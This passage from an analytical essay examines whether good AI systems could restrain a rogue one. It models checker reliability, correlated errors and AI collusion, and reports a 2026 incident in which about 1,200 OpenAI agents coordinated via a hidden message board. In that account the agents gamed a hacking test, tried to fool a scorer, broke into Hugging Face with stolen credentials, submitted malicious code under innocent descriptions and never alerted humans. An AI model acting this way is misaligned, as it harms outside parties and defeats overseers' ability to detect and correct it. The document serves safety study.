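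So far, describing systems more finely has mostly lowered the estimate. A finer description can also raise the estimate, because counting the systems above the catastrophe threshold misses groups that could cause a catastrophe together even though no member could alone.

Suppose that each of 20 systems has a 0.1% chance of being over the threshold and a separate 5% chance of being partly bad, which means harmless alone but dangerous alongside another partly bad system. The chance that at least one system is over the threshold is 2%, and the chance that at least two are partly bad is 26%. If partly bad systems combine one time in ten, the total chance of a catastrophic system or combination is between 4% and 5%. If they always combine, it is about 28%.

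The danger from combinations also grows faster with the number of systems than the danger from a single system does, because 20 systems form 190 pairs and 40 form 780. Going from 20 systems to 40 raises the chance that one is over the threshold from 2% to 4%, and the chance that at least two are partly bad from 26% to 60%.

Carlsmith's argument already allows for the possibility that no single AI is catastrophic. It counts the damage that power-seeking AIs do collectively, and asks whether their power-seeking will disempower humanity in aggregate. Carlsmith also describes how a company might automate a chief executive's planning with several simpler systems. One proposes plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, a third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the chosen plan into tasks. None of the four is trying to run the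 company, but together they pursue a long-term objective. The company in his example sets this up on purpose, though he thinks interacting systems could also come to behave this way without anyone designing them to. If the third system predicted poorly what people would find ethical, the combined system could pursue profit ruthlessly, even though a test of any one part might reveal only a modest error.

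Some harmful combinations involve no faulty system. Großmann imagines a small group of hackers who meet an unfamiliar kind of software and would normally give up. An AI explains how the software is built, interprets its records and adapts some existing code. Each piece of help is permissible on its own, but together they may make the attack feasible. The calculation of p leaves out such cases because no AI in them is misaligned. However, this example is far from a catastrophe, and Großmann acknowledges that the experiments he cites on groups of AIs do not establish that the individual AIs were perfectly aligned beforehand.

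Dangerous combinations of AI systems are hard to rule out in advance. *Safety Cases* (2024), a guide to arguing that an AI is safe enough to deploy, warns that its arguments suit a single system or a small collection and are generally impractical for a large collection. It compares a dangerous AI to a robber who might steal a diamond. If there is only one robber, we have good reason to expect no theft if he is in jail or is an infant who can't yet walk. But if a jailed robber knows the code to the safe and a free one doesn't, the diamond is secure only as long as the two can't talk.

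## Recalculating how well good systems restrain a bad one

Once a system is over the catastrophe threshold, everything depends on whether something stops it. The checking reply answers that other AI systems will. Call any system that might help to stop the rogue a checker. To contribute, a checker has to get through six steps:

1. Notice what the rogue is doing.
2. Recognise that it is wrong.
3. Be willing to act.
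4. Have the means to act.
5. Act in time.
6. Work with other checkers, if none of them can stop the rogue alone.

If a checker has a 90% chance of completing each of six steps, given that it completed the earlier ones, it will complete all six only 53% of the time. So even if most systems are aligned, they won't necessarily stop a rogue.

### Where a partly misaligned checker fails

Whether a system notices an attack depends mostly on how careful it is. The careless worker has good aims but skips checks, so it will miss some attacks more or less at random.

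A checker can also see an attack and mistake it for permitted work. The monitor that would have missed the Mythos 5 incident could fail without having bad aims, just by relying on an account written by the system it was checking.

Willingness to restrain a rogue is the hardest thing to infer from the label "aligned". The AI that cares only about obscure mathematics will do nothing, and one that works for a wage may take a better offer. The flatterer will report a rogue if its user wants to hear about one, but perhaps not if the rogue is the user's favourite product. The loyal servant will do whatever the blackmailer prefers. Each could have a spotless record because nobody had yet asked it to act against another powerful AI.

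To stop a rogue AI, a checker may need the power to freeze accounts, block network traffic or shut down other systems. But that extra access can push the checker itself over the catastrophe threshold, even if its aims stay the same. People who only half trust a checker therefore have good reason to keep it weak, although a weak checker may be no use in an emergency.

LeCun's AI police are tools, so they wait for an order and may act too late. If approval takes an hour and the attack takes ten minutes, they fail even though they did exactly what their designers wanted. AI police that act without approval are faster, but their mistakes are harder to stop.

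Finally, checkers that must work together need to agree on which system is the rogue and what to do about it. An inconsistent checker, which would act on one run but not the next, makes it hard for the others to plan.

### How an unreliable ally does harm

A checker that fails to act is at worst useless. Other failures leave people worse off than they would be without the checker.

False alarms limit how well good systems can restrain a bad one. Suppose that one system in 1,000 is a rogue, and that a checker flags 90% of rogues and 1% of sound systems. For every 1,000 systems, it will flag about one rogue and ten sound systems, so more than 90% of its alarms will be false. If people act on every alarm, they will shut down many sound systems, some of which may be checkers themselves, but if they learn to ignore alarms, they will miss the real one.

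False confidence is harder to see. A company that installs an AI checker may cut back on human review or release its next system sooner. If the checker catches less than the precautions it replaced, the company is less safe than before but believes it is safer. The cheat is especially dangerous here because it responds to impossible tasks by faking the result, and nobody can fully confirm that no system on a large network has gone rogue.

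A checker can also join the rogue. The defence then loses a member, and the rogue gains whatever access people gave the checker to do its job.

### A model of many AIs restraining one

*"Redundant" AI alignment*, a blog post, mathematically models the reply that other AIs would restrain a rogue one. Each of n AIs has a capability x, a single number for how powerful it is, and a probability p of trying to escape human control. If one tries, the others stop it if their combined capability exceeds its own.

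The analysis starts with two extreme cases. If AIs can't cooperate at all, only the most capable AI can escape, because every other AI faces at least one that is stronger. The chance of catastrophe is then the chance that the most capable AI goes rogue. Adding AIs doesn't reduce this chance, and it increases the chance if more capable AIs are more likely to go rogue, since a larger group tends to have a more capable top member. If AIs cooperate perfectly, their capabilities add up, and adding more almost always lowers the chance of catastrophe.

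Reality probably lies in between, so the author adds a collaboration cost c and an advantage a. If M checkers work together:

combined capability = a × (sum of their capabilities) / Mᶜ

The checkers choose whichever team gives the highest figure. They cooperate perfectly when c is 0, and the strongest checker does best alone when c is 1 or more. For nine checkers of capability 1, with a = 1, the combined capability is 9 if c is 0, 3 if c is 0.5, and 1 if c is 1. If a is below 1, escaping is easier than catching. The author thinks this more likely than the reverse, because a rogue can hide its intentions until it has a good opportunity.

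Nobody knows these quantities, so the author assumes a range for each. On average, p is 5%, and c is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The middle value for a is about 0.37, which favours the rogue considerably. Capabilities start fairly close together and then spread out, because each improvement multiplies an AI's capability instead of adding a fixed amount.

With 10 AIs at the early stage, the author is 95% confident that the chance of catastrophe is at most 15%. With 200 AIs, that limit falls to 1%. At the later stage, when capabilities have spread out, chances above 10% remain quite likely even with 200 AIs. This is because the author assumes that an AI one standard deviation above the median is about 2.7 times as capable as the median AI at the early stage, but about 24 times as capable at the later stage. The strongest AI can then be more capable than any coalition the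 others can form.

The author would feel comfortable recommending redundancy while superhuman AI is in its early stages, but expects redundancy to become less effective, perhaps quickly. He or she calls the post a first look and invites readers to substitute their own assumptions. The post leaves open whether several rogues might cooperate in secret and whether the capabilities are independent of each other. They probably aren't, since many systems run on the same few models.

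### When some of the checkers do not act

The model assumes that every AI except the rogue contributes as much as it can, though checkers may be weak or bad at cooperating. In an illustrative extension without that assumption, nine checkers of capability 1 face a rogue of capability 2.5, with c = 0.5 and a = 1. If M checkers act, their combined capability is the square root of M. Six checkers reach 2.45, just short of the rogue's 2.5, and seven reach 2.65, so at least seven of the nine must act to restrain it.

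| How the checkers behave | Each acts with probability 0.9 | Each acts with probability 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts or fails independently | Rogue stopped 95% of the time | 23% |
| All act or none does | 90% | 60% |

The model's capabilities and collaboration cost already cover means and cooperation, so the probability of acting covers the other four steps: noticing, recognising, being willing and being in time. A checker that gets through each step a little over 97% of the time will act nine times in ten, but at 88% per step it will act only six times in ten. This modest drop at each step cuts the success of independent checkers from 95% to 23%.

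When checkers tend to act or fail together, they are less likely to restrain a bad system if each is reliable, but more likely to if each is unreliable. Suppose there are nine checkers and seven must act. If each acts with probability 0.9, an average of 8.1 act, so independent failures usually leave enough. If each acts with probability 0.6, an average of 5.4 act, and they rarely reach seven unless something makes them act together.

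These figures are for a single attempt. The chance that independent checkers of the better sort stop ten separate attempts in a row is only about 58%. But if "all or none" reflects a permanent trait, so that either all nine systems are the sort that defends people or none is, the chance of stopping all ten attempts is still 90%, because a group that stops the first attempt will also stop the rest.

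Defection does more damage than one would expect from the number of systems that defect. The next table assumes that the remaining checkers act independently and that the rogue's side faces the same collaboration penalty.

| Checkers that join the rogue | Checkers left | Number that must act | Stopped, if each acts with probability 0.9 | Stopped, if each acts with probability 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
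| 0 | 9 | 7 | 95% | 23% |
| 1 | 8 | 7 | 81% | 11% |
| 2 | 7 | 7 | 48% | 3% |
| 3 | 6 | More than are left | 0% | 0% |

Most of the harm here comes from losing defenders, since a weak defector adds little to the rogue's strength. A defector with access to an important system would do more harm than the table shows.

The example also assumes fairly favorable conditions for the checkers. If a were 0.37, the author's middle value, all nine together could restrain only a rogue of capability 1.1, barely stronger than any one of them. But if the checkers lost no capability by working together, any three could stop the rogue, and even the less reliable nine would succeed about 97% of the time. People who disagree about the checking reply may therefore disagree mainly about how well AIs would work together.

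### Whether AI systems make the same mistakes

These calculations depend heavily on how independent the good systems are of one another. Researchers have tried to measure this independence, nearly always by studying mistakes on questions with known answers. Their results therefore bear on whether systems would notice and recognise a problem, not on whether they would be willing to act on it.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had guessed at random among the wrong answers. Models from the same company or with the same basic design shared errors more often. So did more accurate models, even when their makers and designs were different.

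Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models. Accurate models agree often simply because they are both right, so a fair measure of similarity has to subtract that. In its simplest form:

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. If they match on 91% instead, their similarity is 0.5, because 91% is halfway between 82% and 100%. Goel and colleagues refined this measure to count different wrong answers as disagreement and to use the probabilities that models assign to each answer. They compared each model only with models of similar accuracy from other developers, and similarity still rose with capability.

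They also found that models used as judges favour models that resemble them. One of Alibaba's Qwen models, acting as a judge, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of the answers from a Llama model made by Meta. Yet on a multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%. The preference for similar models persisted across judges after the researchers controlled for accuracy, though Goel and colleagues acknowledge that this is a correlation and doesn't establish a cause. A checker might be too lenient with a rogue AI that reasons as it does, although the judges in this study were marking answers, not conduct.

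How many independent checkers is a group really worth? Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and took the majority answer of 100 people as correct. If k judges have an average correlation r between their errors, then:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

In the main test the correlation r was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above about 2.6. The panel was right 72% of the time, almost exactly as often as its best member, while independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. Choosing only one judge from each family did not help, and asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

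All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 questions, and that answer was wrong 9.1% of the time. If the judges had made errors independently, the expected rate would have been about 0.02%. Agreement among a group of AI checkers could therefore create false confidence.

Kohli's figures also partly support the checking reply, because a defence doesn't always need a majority. A typical judge was wrong on about 32% of the questions, but all nine were wrong on only 5%. If one correct alarm were enough, nine similar checkers would still be much better than one. The drawback would be false alarms, since at least one judge was wrong on 71% of the questions, and people would need another way to tell which alarm to believe.

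Later work supports the general picture, but the right count depends on what the panel is for. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that 32 judges gave only about two effective votes by a measure like Kohli's, but that their errors were as varied as those of four to six independently chosen people. Replacing at most two members of a small panel often improved both its accuracy and its variety. The removed models were among the best individually and their replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd, so the best group of checkers may include some that are weaker individually.

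Copies of one model are worth even less. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten honest agents running on the same model had the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent forecasters. Using models from different companies may not solve the problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. Some of that correlation is unavoidable, because even independent forecasters tend to be wrong together when something unlikely happens. Still, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cautions that counting companies or model families may overstate a group's diversity, and recommends measuring how the models behave.

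*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) raises a fair objection to such findings. Whether models agree "too much" depends on what one assumes independence looks like, and on which models and questions one picks. Models may fail together because a question is hard, for example, and not because they share a flaw. This distinction matters a great deal for explaining the agreement but less for relying on the models for protection, because an attack that every checker misses goes undetected even if they missed it only because it was hard to catch.

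One rough way to model a correlation like Kohli's is to assume that the nine checkers all act or all fail together 39% of the time and otherwise act independently. They would then stop the rogue 93% of the time if each acts with probability 0.9, and 38% of the time if each acts with probability 0.6. Other patterns with the same average correlation would give somewhat different figures, and a correlation between errors on sentence puzzles may be a poor guide to how checkers behave in a crisis.

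Willingness could be more or less similar across systems than these errors are. Most of the models in AISI's replays often continued an attack even though, when asked, they recognised it as harmful, which suggests a common weakness. But attack rates in AISI's invented exercises varied widely, even between models from the same company, so systems need not all share the same weakness.

### Safety methods with the same weaknesses

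Shared training methods are one reason to expect faults of willingness to coincide. Dung and Mai examine seven methods of aligning AI against seven general conditions in which a method might fail. Three of the methods are cheap and fit the usual way of training models: learning from human ratings, learning from AI ratings, and training a stronger model on a weaker supervisor's judgments. All three are vulnerable to the same five conditions:

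- AI capability grows to an extreme level or in sudden jumps.
- Models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned.
- Narrow training sets off broad misconduct, as in the experiments on insecure code.
- Judging a piece of work turns out to be nearly as hard as doing it.
- Good conduct in training carries over to new situations in a dangerous way.

The two methods that rely on AI judgments are also vulnerable to collusion between AIs.

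If most developers use these methods, the conditions that make one system go rogue may also weaken many of the systems meant to check it. The alternatives with the fewest weaknesses are expensive or would produce less capable systems, so competing companies have little reason to adopt them. Dung and Mai see more promise in combining two moderately costly methods. One has AIs argue against each other in front of a human judge, and the other works on a model's internal representations. The two have only one clear weakness in common, which concerns how good conduct carries over to new situations. The analysis is theoretical, and Dung and Mai call it highly exploratory, so it is better evidence that shared weaknesses are plausible than of how common they are.

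### The case for mutual restraint

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, makes one of the best cases that AIs can check one another in *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, on the blog Cold Takes. He thinks the right "checks and balances" might protect people even if none of the AIs would be safe alone. AIs could criticise each other's plans, examine each other's internal workings and carry out random audits.

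His argument doesn't require the checkers to share human values. An AI with a hidden goal might find a weakness in a computer system and keep quiet about it, saving it for later. But an AI rewarded only for finding and fixing weaknesses gains more by revealing the weakness than by almost anything else. If several such AIs compete, each rewarded for what the others overlooked, silence becomes riskier because a rival may report the weakness first. An AI's willingness to report weaknesses therefore depends on its training and incentives, which people can influence, rather than on its deepest aims.

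Karnofsky also wants the AIs to differ from each other so that they can't easily coordinate. Some could be less capable but safer. A powerful AI would then have to deceive a range of systems with different strengths, as well as its human overseers. Li and colleagues' finding that weaker models can improve a panel gives this idea some support, at least for spotting errors.

Two other reasons for hope don't depend on catching the rogue in the act. If checkers spend years repairing weaknesses in software, a rogue will find fewer to exploit. A rogue that tries to take everything also threatens other AIs, so even a selfish AI has a reason to oppose it. The second reason for hope is weaker than it looks, because an AI that helps defeat a rogue out of self-interest has no particular reason to hand control back to people afterwards.

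Karnofsky acknowledges that the plan could fail in several ways. The AIs might coordinate against people after all. An argument between two AIs might become too difficult for people to judge, as if an eight-year-old had to decide which of two adults was lying. Or change might come so quickly that methods which worked on AIs of roughly human ability fail without warning on stranger and more powerful ones. He thinks the chances are much better if developers proceed cautiously, but he recognises in *Racing through a minefield* (2022) that someone less careful may then develop powerful AI first. Interviewed in July 2025 for 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he put the odds of things going well at about 50-50, even if humanity stays reckless.

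### The case against it

In the companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that such plans mostly make it harder to see where they would fail. They think people who can't get one AI to do good work are unlikely to do better by adding more, because each new AI brings new ways to fail. They also argue that catching an AI cheating is little use to people who don't know how to build a better one. And they don't expect people to get a complicated arrangement of AIs right on the first try, with no chance to learn from mistakes.

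The worked example shows where the first of these arguments is too strong. One checker of capability 1 has no chance against a rogue AI of capability 2.5, but nine reliable ones usually win. So adding more AIs helps if most of them are willing to act and they fail in different ways. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that these conditions hold, because they expect every superintelligence built by present methods to be misaligned.

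According to another page of the companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, AIs that can't yet verify each other's promises might redesign themselves until they can. People could not do the same. In the redundancy model, the collaboration cost would then be low among AIs and high between AIs and people. A low cost among AIs would make an alliance of bad checkers more dangerous, but it would also help checkers that were on our side, since any three of the nine could then stop the rogue.

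*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* reaches a similar conclusion without relying on exotic technology. It points out that powerful groups who hate each other often join forces against weaker ones. In an imagined example, a tribe tries to play two colonial powers off against each other. The colonisers talk to each other far more often than either talks to the tribe, so they see through the scheme, make each other better offers and divide the territory. AIs that negotiate faster with each other than with people could exclude people in the same way.

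A reader's reply under the post is more relevant to partly aligned systems than the post itself. The reader argues that misaligned AIs have unrelated goals, but partly aligned ones share some concern for humanity. That gives them a natural reason to cooperate, as democracy did for the Allies in the Second World War. The misaligned AIs might then form their own coalition out of necessity. The reader also disputes the history, because colonial powers fought each other constantly and some tribes did better than others by choosing the right ally. The post's author conceded that this was a stronger argument than the one the post set out to refute.

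This is a good reply, and it changes what has to be true for the good systems to restrain a bad one. The partly aligned AIs don't have to be perfect, but enough of them have to care about the same thing at the same time, and their coalition has to be stronger than the opposing one. Which coalition is stronger will depend heavily on when the contest happens. A coalition can outweigh a rogue that appears while many AIs have similar abilities, but even a large and loyal one may be too weak to stop a rogue that appears after one developer has pulled far ahead.

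## What about 1,200 agents did when their peers broke the rules

Whether good systems can restrain a bad one depends heavily on how many of them act when they see others doing wrong. The calculations so far used invented figures for this. In July 2026 OpenAI accidentally produced some real evidence, when more than a thousand of its AI agents saw other agents cheat on a test and then break into another company's systems. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what the agents did from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR and Ryan Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

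### The message board and the attack

OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified weakness and bring back a piece of hidden data. The test's designers estimate that 30–40% of the targets were impossible to break into this way, which they had not intended. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but some that were looking for ways to cheat found they could leave each other messages in a shared store of software. On 8 July one of them started a message board.

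Within hours, agents on the board had found a way to work out the right answer to any task without solving it. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they believed a scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had got the answer improperly. OpenAI had not set up any such check, but hundreds of agents spent the next few days looking for ways to fool the imagined scorer.

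On 11 July one agent found a way into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hundreds of others joined in, mostly hoping to learn how the scorer worked. Early on 12 July most of the agents stopped running at the same moment, and investigators could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. According to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, the attack required an emergency response but did no major damage to Hugging Face or its customers.

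### How many joined and how many objected

| What the agents did | Number | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Used the message board | About 1,200 | Tens of thousands that OpenAI launched |
| Took part in the attack | About 700 | The 1,200 or so on the board |
| Joined quickly once the attack was under way | More than 90% | 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before it began |
| Considered alerting a human | 3 to 6 | About 1,300 transcripts |
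| Alerted a human | 0 | About 1,300 transcripts |

The 700 attackers were 58% of everyone who ever used the board. The figure of more than 90% is probably a better measure of how agents responded to the attack, because it covers only the 533 already on the board when the attack began. But it includes some agents that took part only briefly. At most 53 of the 533 did not join quickly, and they may have been busy with other projects, so their not joining doesn't show that they objected.

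Most of OpenAI's agents never found the board, and those that did usually found it because they were already looking for a way to cheat. So the 90% is the rate at which agents that had begun to break the rules went on to break more serious ones, and neither percentage describes OpenAI's agents in general.

The investigators had an AI classifier search all the transcripts for agents that had tried to warn people or thought about it. It returned ten possible cases, some of them false alarms. In the real ones, the agents considered telling a human and then dropped the idea. Some decided that reporting wasn't their task. Others saw no obvious way to report, though they didn't look for one, and by then agents on the message board had internet access. Some took their concerns to the board instead. One agent saw a secret key in the logs and posted an urgent call to the other agents to contain the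 problem.

These reasons suggest a simple remedy, which is to tell every agent to report misconduct and give it an easy way to do so. Nobody knows whether these agents would have used a reporting channel. OpenAI had shut down the main model involved, so the investigators could not rerun the situation with one.

### Reasons for joining

Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives. Ninety-seven wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts, and 66 had a broader interest in shared infrastructure or passwords. Twenty-five mentioned an assignment from another agent or a division of labour, and 21 wanted to help their peers or the group. (The investigators did not have time to check the classifications in detail.)

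At least one agent cited its peers' behaviour as a reason to continue. It recognised that attacking outside systems was beyond its task, then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The timing is also consistent with agents copying each other. About a fifth of the agents on the board were taking part before one agent confirmed a new way to read Hugging Face's files, and the share then rose rapidly to more than 90%.

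But agents with the same training and the same problem might all have seized the same opportunity without influencing each other. Testing this would require showing some agents the opportunity without telling them that others were using it. The result would matter for the reply that good AIs will stop a bad one. Checkers built differently might have held back if the agents joined in because of a shared disposition, but might have joined in too if the cause was imitation.

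Training is another possible cause. One OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the company had trained its agents to collaborate in some settings, which might explain why they accepted assignments from strangers on the board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI found evidence that training may have inadvertently reinforced some of the behaviour behind the incident.

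The impossible tasks also seem to have mattered a great deal. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), 93% of the tasks that came up on the board belonged to the hardest 22%. This fits the pattern of the invented cheat, which works honestly until it meets a task it can't do. It doesn't prove that agents with easy tasks were more honest, because they had less to discuss.

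### Agents that set limits

One agent refused to take part because it concluded that another agent was probably uploading malicious datasets to get at hidden records. It did not warn anybody, so the attack continued.

Another agent obtained a key that would have let it restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, but it held back because of the "huge ethical risks". As far as the investigators know, it never deleted or restarted anything. However, it kept exploring Hugging Face's systems with stolen credentials.

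In a third case, one agent stopped another. The first agent had found a way to send email and considered politely asking the owner of a private dataset for access. It worried that this might be social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system), so it asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the email as unwanted contact with an outsider, and the first obeyed. The first agent credited the veto to 38148C, which is also the name of the agent that had found working Hugging Face credentials and the first way into the company's systems.

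It is hard to say whether 38148C is aligned. If joining a serious attack on outsiders makes an agent misaligned, then 38148C and about 700 others are misaligned. But that label leaves out that 38148C stopped something it considered wrong, even though doing so somewhat hurt a project it was helping. If keeping some ethical limits is enough to be aligned, then an agent that broke into a company counts as aligned. And the agent that most clearly counts as aligned, the only one that refused outright, was no use as a guard.

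Classifiers that examined between 10 and 30 transcripts found that agents often wrote that they or others were doing something unintended. The investigators saw no case in which an agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of its task. Many agents had therefore noticed the misconduct and recognised it as wrong, the first two steps in restraining a rogue, but almost none were willing to act against it.

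The agents were willing to restrain each other for other reasons. They developed words for pausing work, claiming a resource and vetoing a plan, and other agents often obeyed. The system was unreliable. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a high-stakes proposal, then went ahead when nobody answered. When the system worked, it mostly protected the group's shared project and only occasionally, as with the email, protected anyone outside the group. So agents can be capable of checking each other and still do little to protect people, because they enforce the wrong rules.

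### Why one informer did not end it

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had thought, before he knew the details, that a conspiracy of AIs would be fragile because a single informer could expose it. He withdrew this view in *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*, a Dwarkesh Podcast interview with Cotra, because he now thinks he underrated how alike the agents were. He says that copies of one model with similar instructions are "like one guy".

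The chance that at least one agent tells a human depends heavily on whether the agents act independently. If each of 1,200 agents had an independent 1% chance of telling a human, the chance that all of them stayed silent would be about one in 170,000, and Patel's original argument would have been a good one. But if there was a 1% chance that this model was the informing type, and all its copies behaved alike, the chance of silence would be 99%, however many copies there were.

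Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95% of the attacking agents were copies of one internal research model, and about 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to the public. It is unknown how many independent agents these copies amount to. If their behaviour were as closely correlated as the errors of Kohli's nine judges, 1,200 agents would be equivalent to fewer than three independent ones. Even a correlation of only 0.01 would reduce them to about 92, and if none of 92 independent agents reported their peers, the true reporting rate could still be as high as 3%. The incident is therefore strong evidence about what this model does in this situation, but weak evidence about how often AI systems in general report each other.

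In a later, separate test run, an internal model from the same family as GPT-6 Astra found a key that earlier agents had left behind. According to Axios, it used the key to give itself administrator access at OpenAI. 80,000 Hours adds that the agents in this run had taken no part in the Hugging Face attack, and that their activity finally set off OpenAI's alarm on 19 July. So a model with different training came across signs of a break-in and exploited them. This is only a little evidence, because it is one case and the same company made both models.

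OpenAI's agents also had no orders to guard against each other and no reward for doing so. By contrast, people direct LeCun's AI police against a rogue AI, and Karnofsky's plan rewards AIs for exposing each other's faults. The incident tested whether ordinary working agents will volunteer as guards, and it went badly. It is much weaker evidence about systems that people train and reward only for guarding.

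The low stakes also limit what can be concluded. The agents were mostly trying to pass a test, and an agent that tolerates cheating or even a break-in might still object to an attempt to kill people or seize a government. But breaking into an outside company is a serious crime, and even that did not prompt any agent to write to a human. OpenAI and the investigators had agreed on a scope that did not cover whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances.

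### How far to trust the record

The three investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices and far more text than they could read, so they had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis. Copies of the same model had taken part in the attack, so the investigation was also a small test of using AI to check AI, with mixed results. The analysis agents found a great deal of misconduct, including by copies of their own model, and the investigators did not catch them lying. But the analysis agents often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying.

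In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent description. The analysis agent's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to look again, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because the other agents on the message board had approved the submission. A human investigator would be unlikely to accept approval from accomplices as permission.

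Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that their methods would have failed if the analysis agents had been deliberately deceptive. The classifier could therefore have missed some agents that considered telling a human, which makes the count of three to six uncertain. The finding that no agent alerted a human is probably more reliable. A warning that reached OpenAI or Hugging Face would have left evidence outside the transcripts, and OpenAI only learned that its own agents were responsible about a week after the attack.

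OpenAI also shaped what the public can read. It could remove any non-public information from the report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' private reasoning to 30 excerpts. It set the dates in scope, which left out both the message boards that agents had used during training since May and the break-in at OpenAI after 13 July. The investigators say that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. OpenAI did remove some context about how it trained and used the main model, which matters a good deal for judging whether other companies' models would behave the same way. The investigators took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

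### Cotra's reading and more sceptical ones

Cotra thinks the agents in this incident showed motives much closer to those that would lead to an AI takeover than anything seen six months earlier. Older cases of cheating usually involved one agent and lasted minutes or hours. These agents pursued projects for days, gathered passwords and computer access that might be useful later, and helped each other without an obvious benefit to themselves. She thinks a somewhat more capable group would have a strong motive to set up an unmonitored rogue deployment. She expects agents to be capable of this within about six months, unless AI companies dramatically improve their security.

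The help that agents gave without getting anything in return bears most directly on the reply. In Yudkowsky's story about staples and paperclips, the designer has to give the checker half the universe to keep it silent. The agents here needed no such deal. The investigators found a few explicit trades, but far more often agents shared what they had learned. Some risked failing their own tasks so that others could find out how the scorer worked.

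Sceptics doubt that these were real sacrifices. Many of the volunteers thought they had already failed, because they had seen the answer improperly and expected the scorer to notice. One still had a very large budget of computing time but reasoned that its prospects were "maybe already near zero", so giving up the rest was rational. Another, which had invented this kind of experiment, backed out of a riskier version when its turn came, because the danger to its task seemed greater than the benefit to the others. Cotra accepts that the altruism had limits. The sceptics seem right that "sacrifice" makes some of these decisions sound nobler than they were, but a weaker loyalty is still enough to keep agents from reporting each other.

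A related objection is that describing software in terms of loyalty and sacrifice treats it too much like a person. Cotra answers with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the idea that it makes sense to attribute goals to a system if this helps to predict it, as people do with animals and corporations. She adds that the goals may be as alien to us as an ant's. This answer seems sufficient here, because the reply depends on whether AI systems will act against a rogue, and the agents stayed silent however we describe the cause.

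Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, raised a more damaging doubt in July, before the report came out. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* quotes Shlegeris's warning that OpenAI may not have given some of the models any alignment training, in which case the incident can't show that such training fails. The report only partly settles this. OpenAI told the investigators that the main model, which was behind 95% of the attackers, was a research model not intended for release, and their understanding was that nobody had built it to comply with every request or to demonstrate dangerous behaviour. But part of its training history is missing, so the objection still applies to that model. It is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, a public product that ran with its hacking filters switched off.

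Others took comfort from how little harm the agents did. Scott Alexander, the blog's author, attributes a view like this to the economist Tyler Cowen and compares it to learning you have cancer and feeling reassured because the first symptom is a mild cough. The analogy works against anyone who infers that later incidents will also be mild, but it doesn't show that they will be severe. Cotra herself finds it reassuring that the agents paid little attention to humans and rarely tried to deceive them. But she suspects that this was an accident of the situation, because the agents expected an automated scorer, and that they might have worked just as hard to fool human reviewers if they had expected them.

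Patel is more hopeful and concludes that the world needs many independently built models, because a model is more likely to report a conspiracy among unrelated models than one among its own copies. Cotra doubts that openly available models could keep the leading ones in check, since they will be much less capable. Hugging Face had trouble with both kinds of model when it responded to the attack. According to Astral Codex Ten, the company asked leading commercial models for help, but they refused because their safeguards mistook its defensive requests for hacking. It then turned to GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, which explained some of the technical details but could not identify the attacker. By then the agents had taken what they were looking for.

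## Judging systems that serve people who disagree

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being ordered to, but an AI can also do great harm by obeying an order. An AI that loyally serves a blackmailer is aligned with the blackmailer and with hardly anyone else, so a description of an AI as "aligned" is incomplete unless it says with whom. When many powerful AIs serve principals who disagree, anyone who expects good AIs to stop a bad one also has to specify which principals' AIs will stop which others.

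### One or many people, one or many AIs

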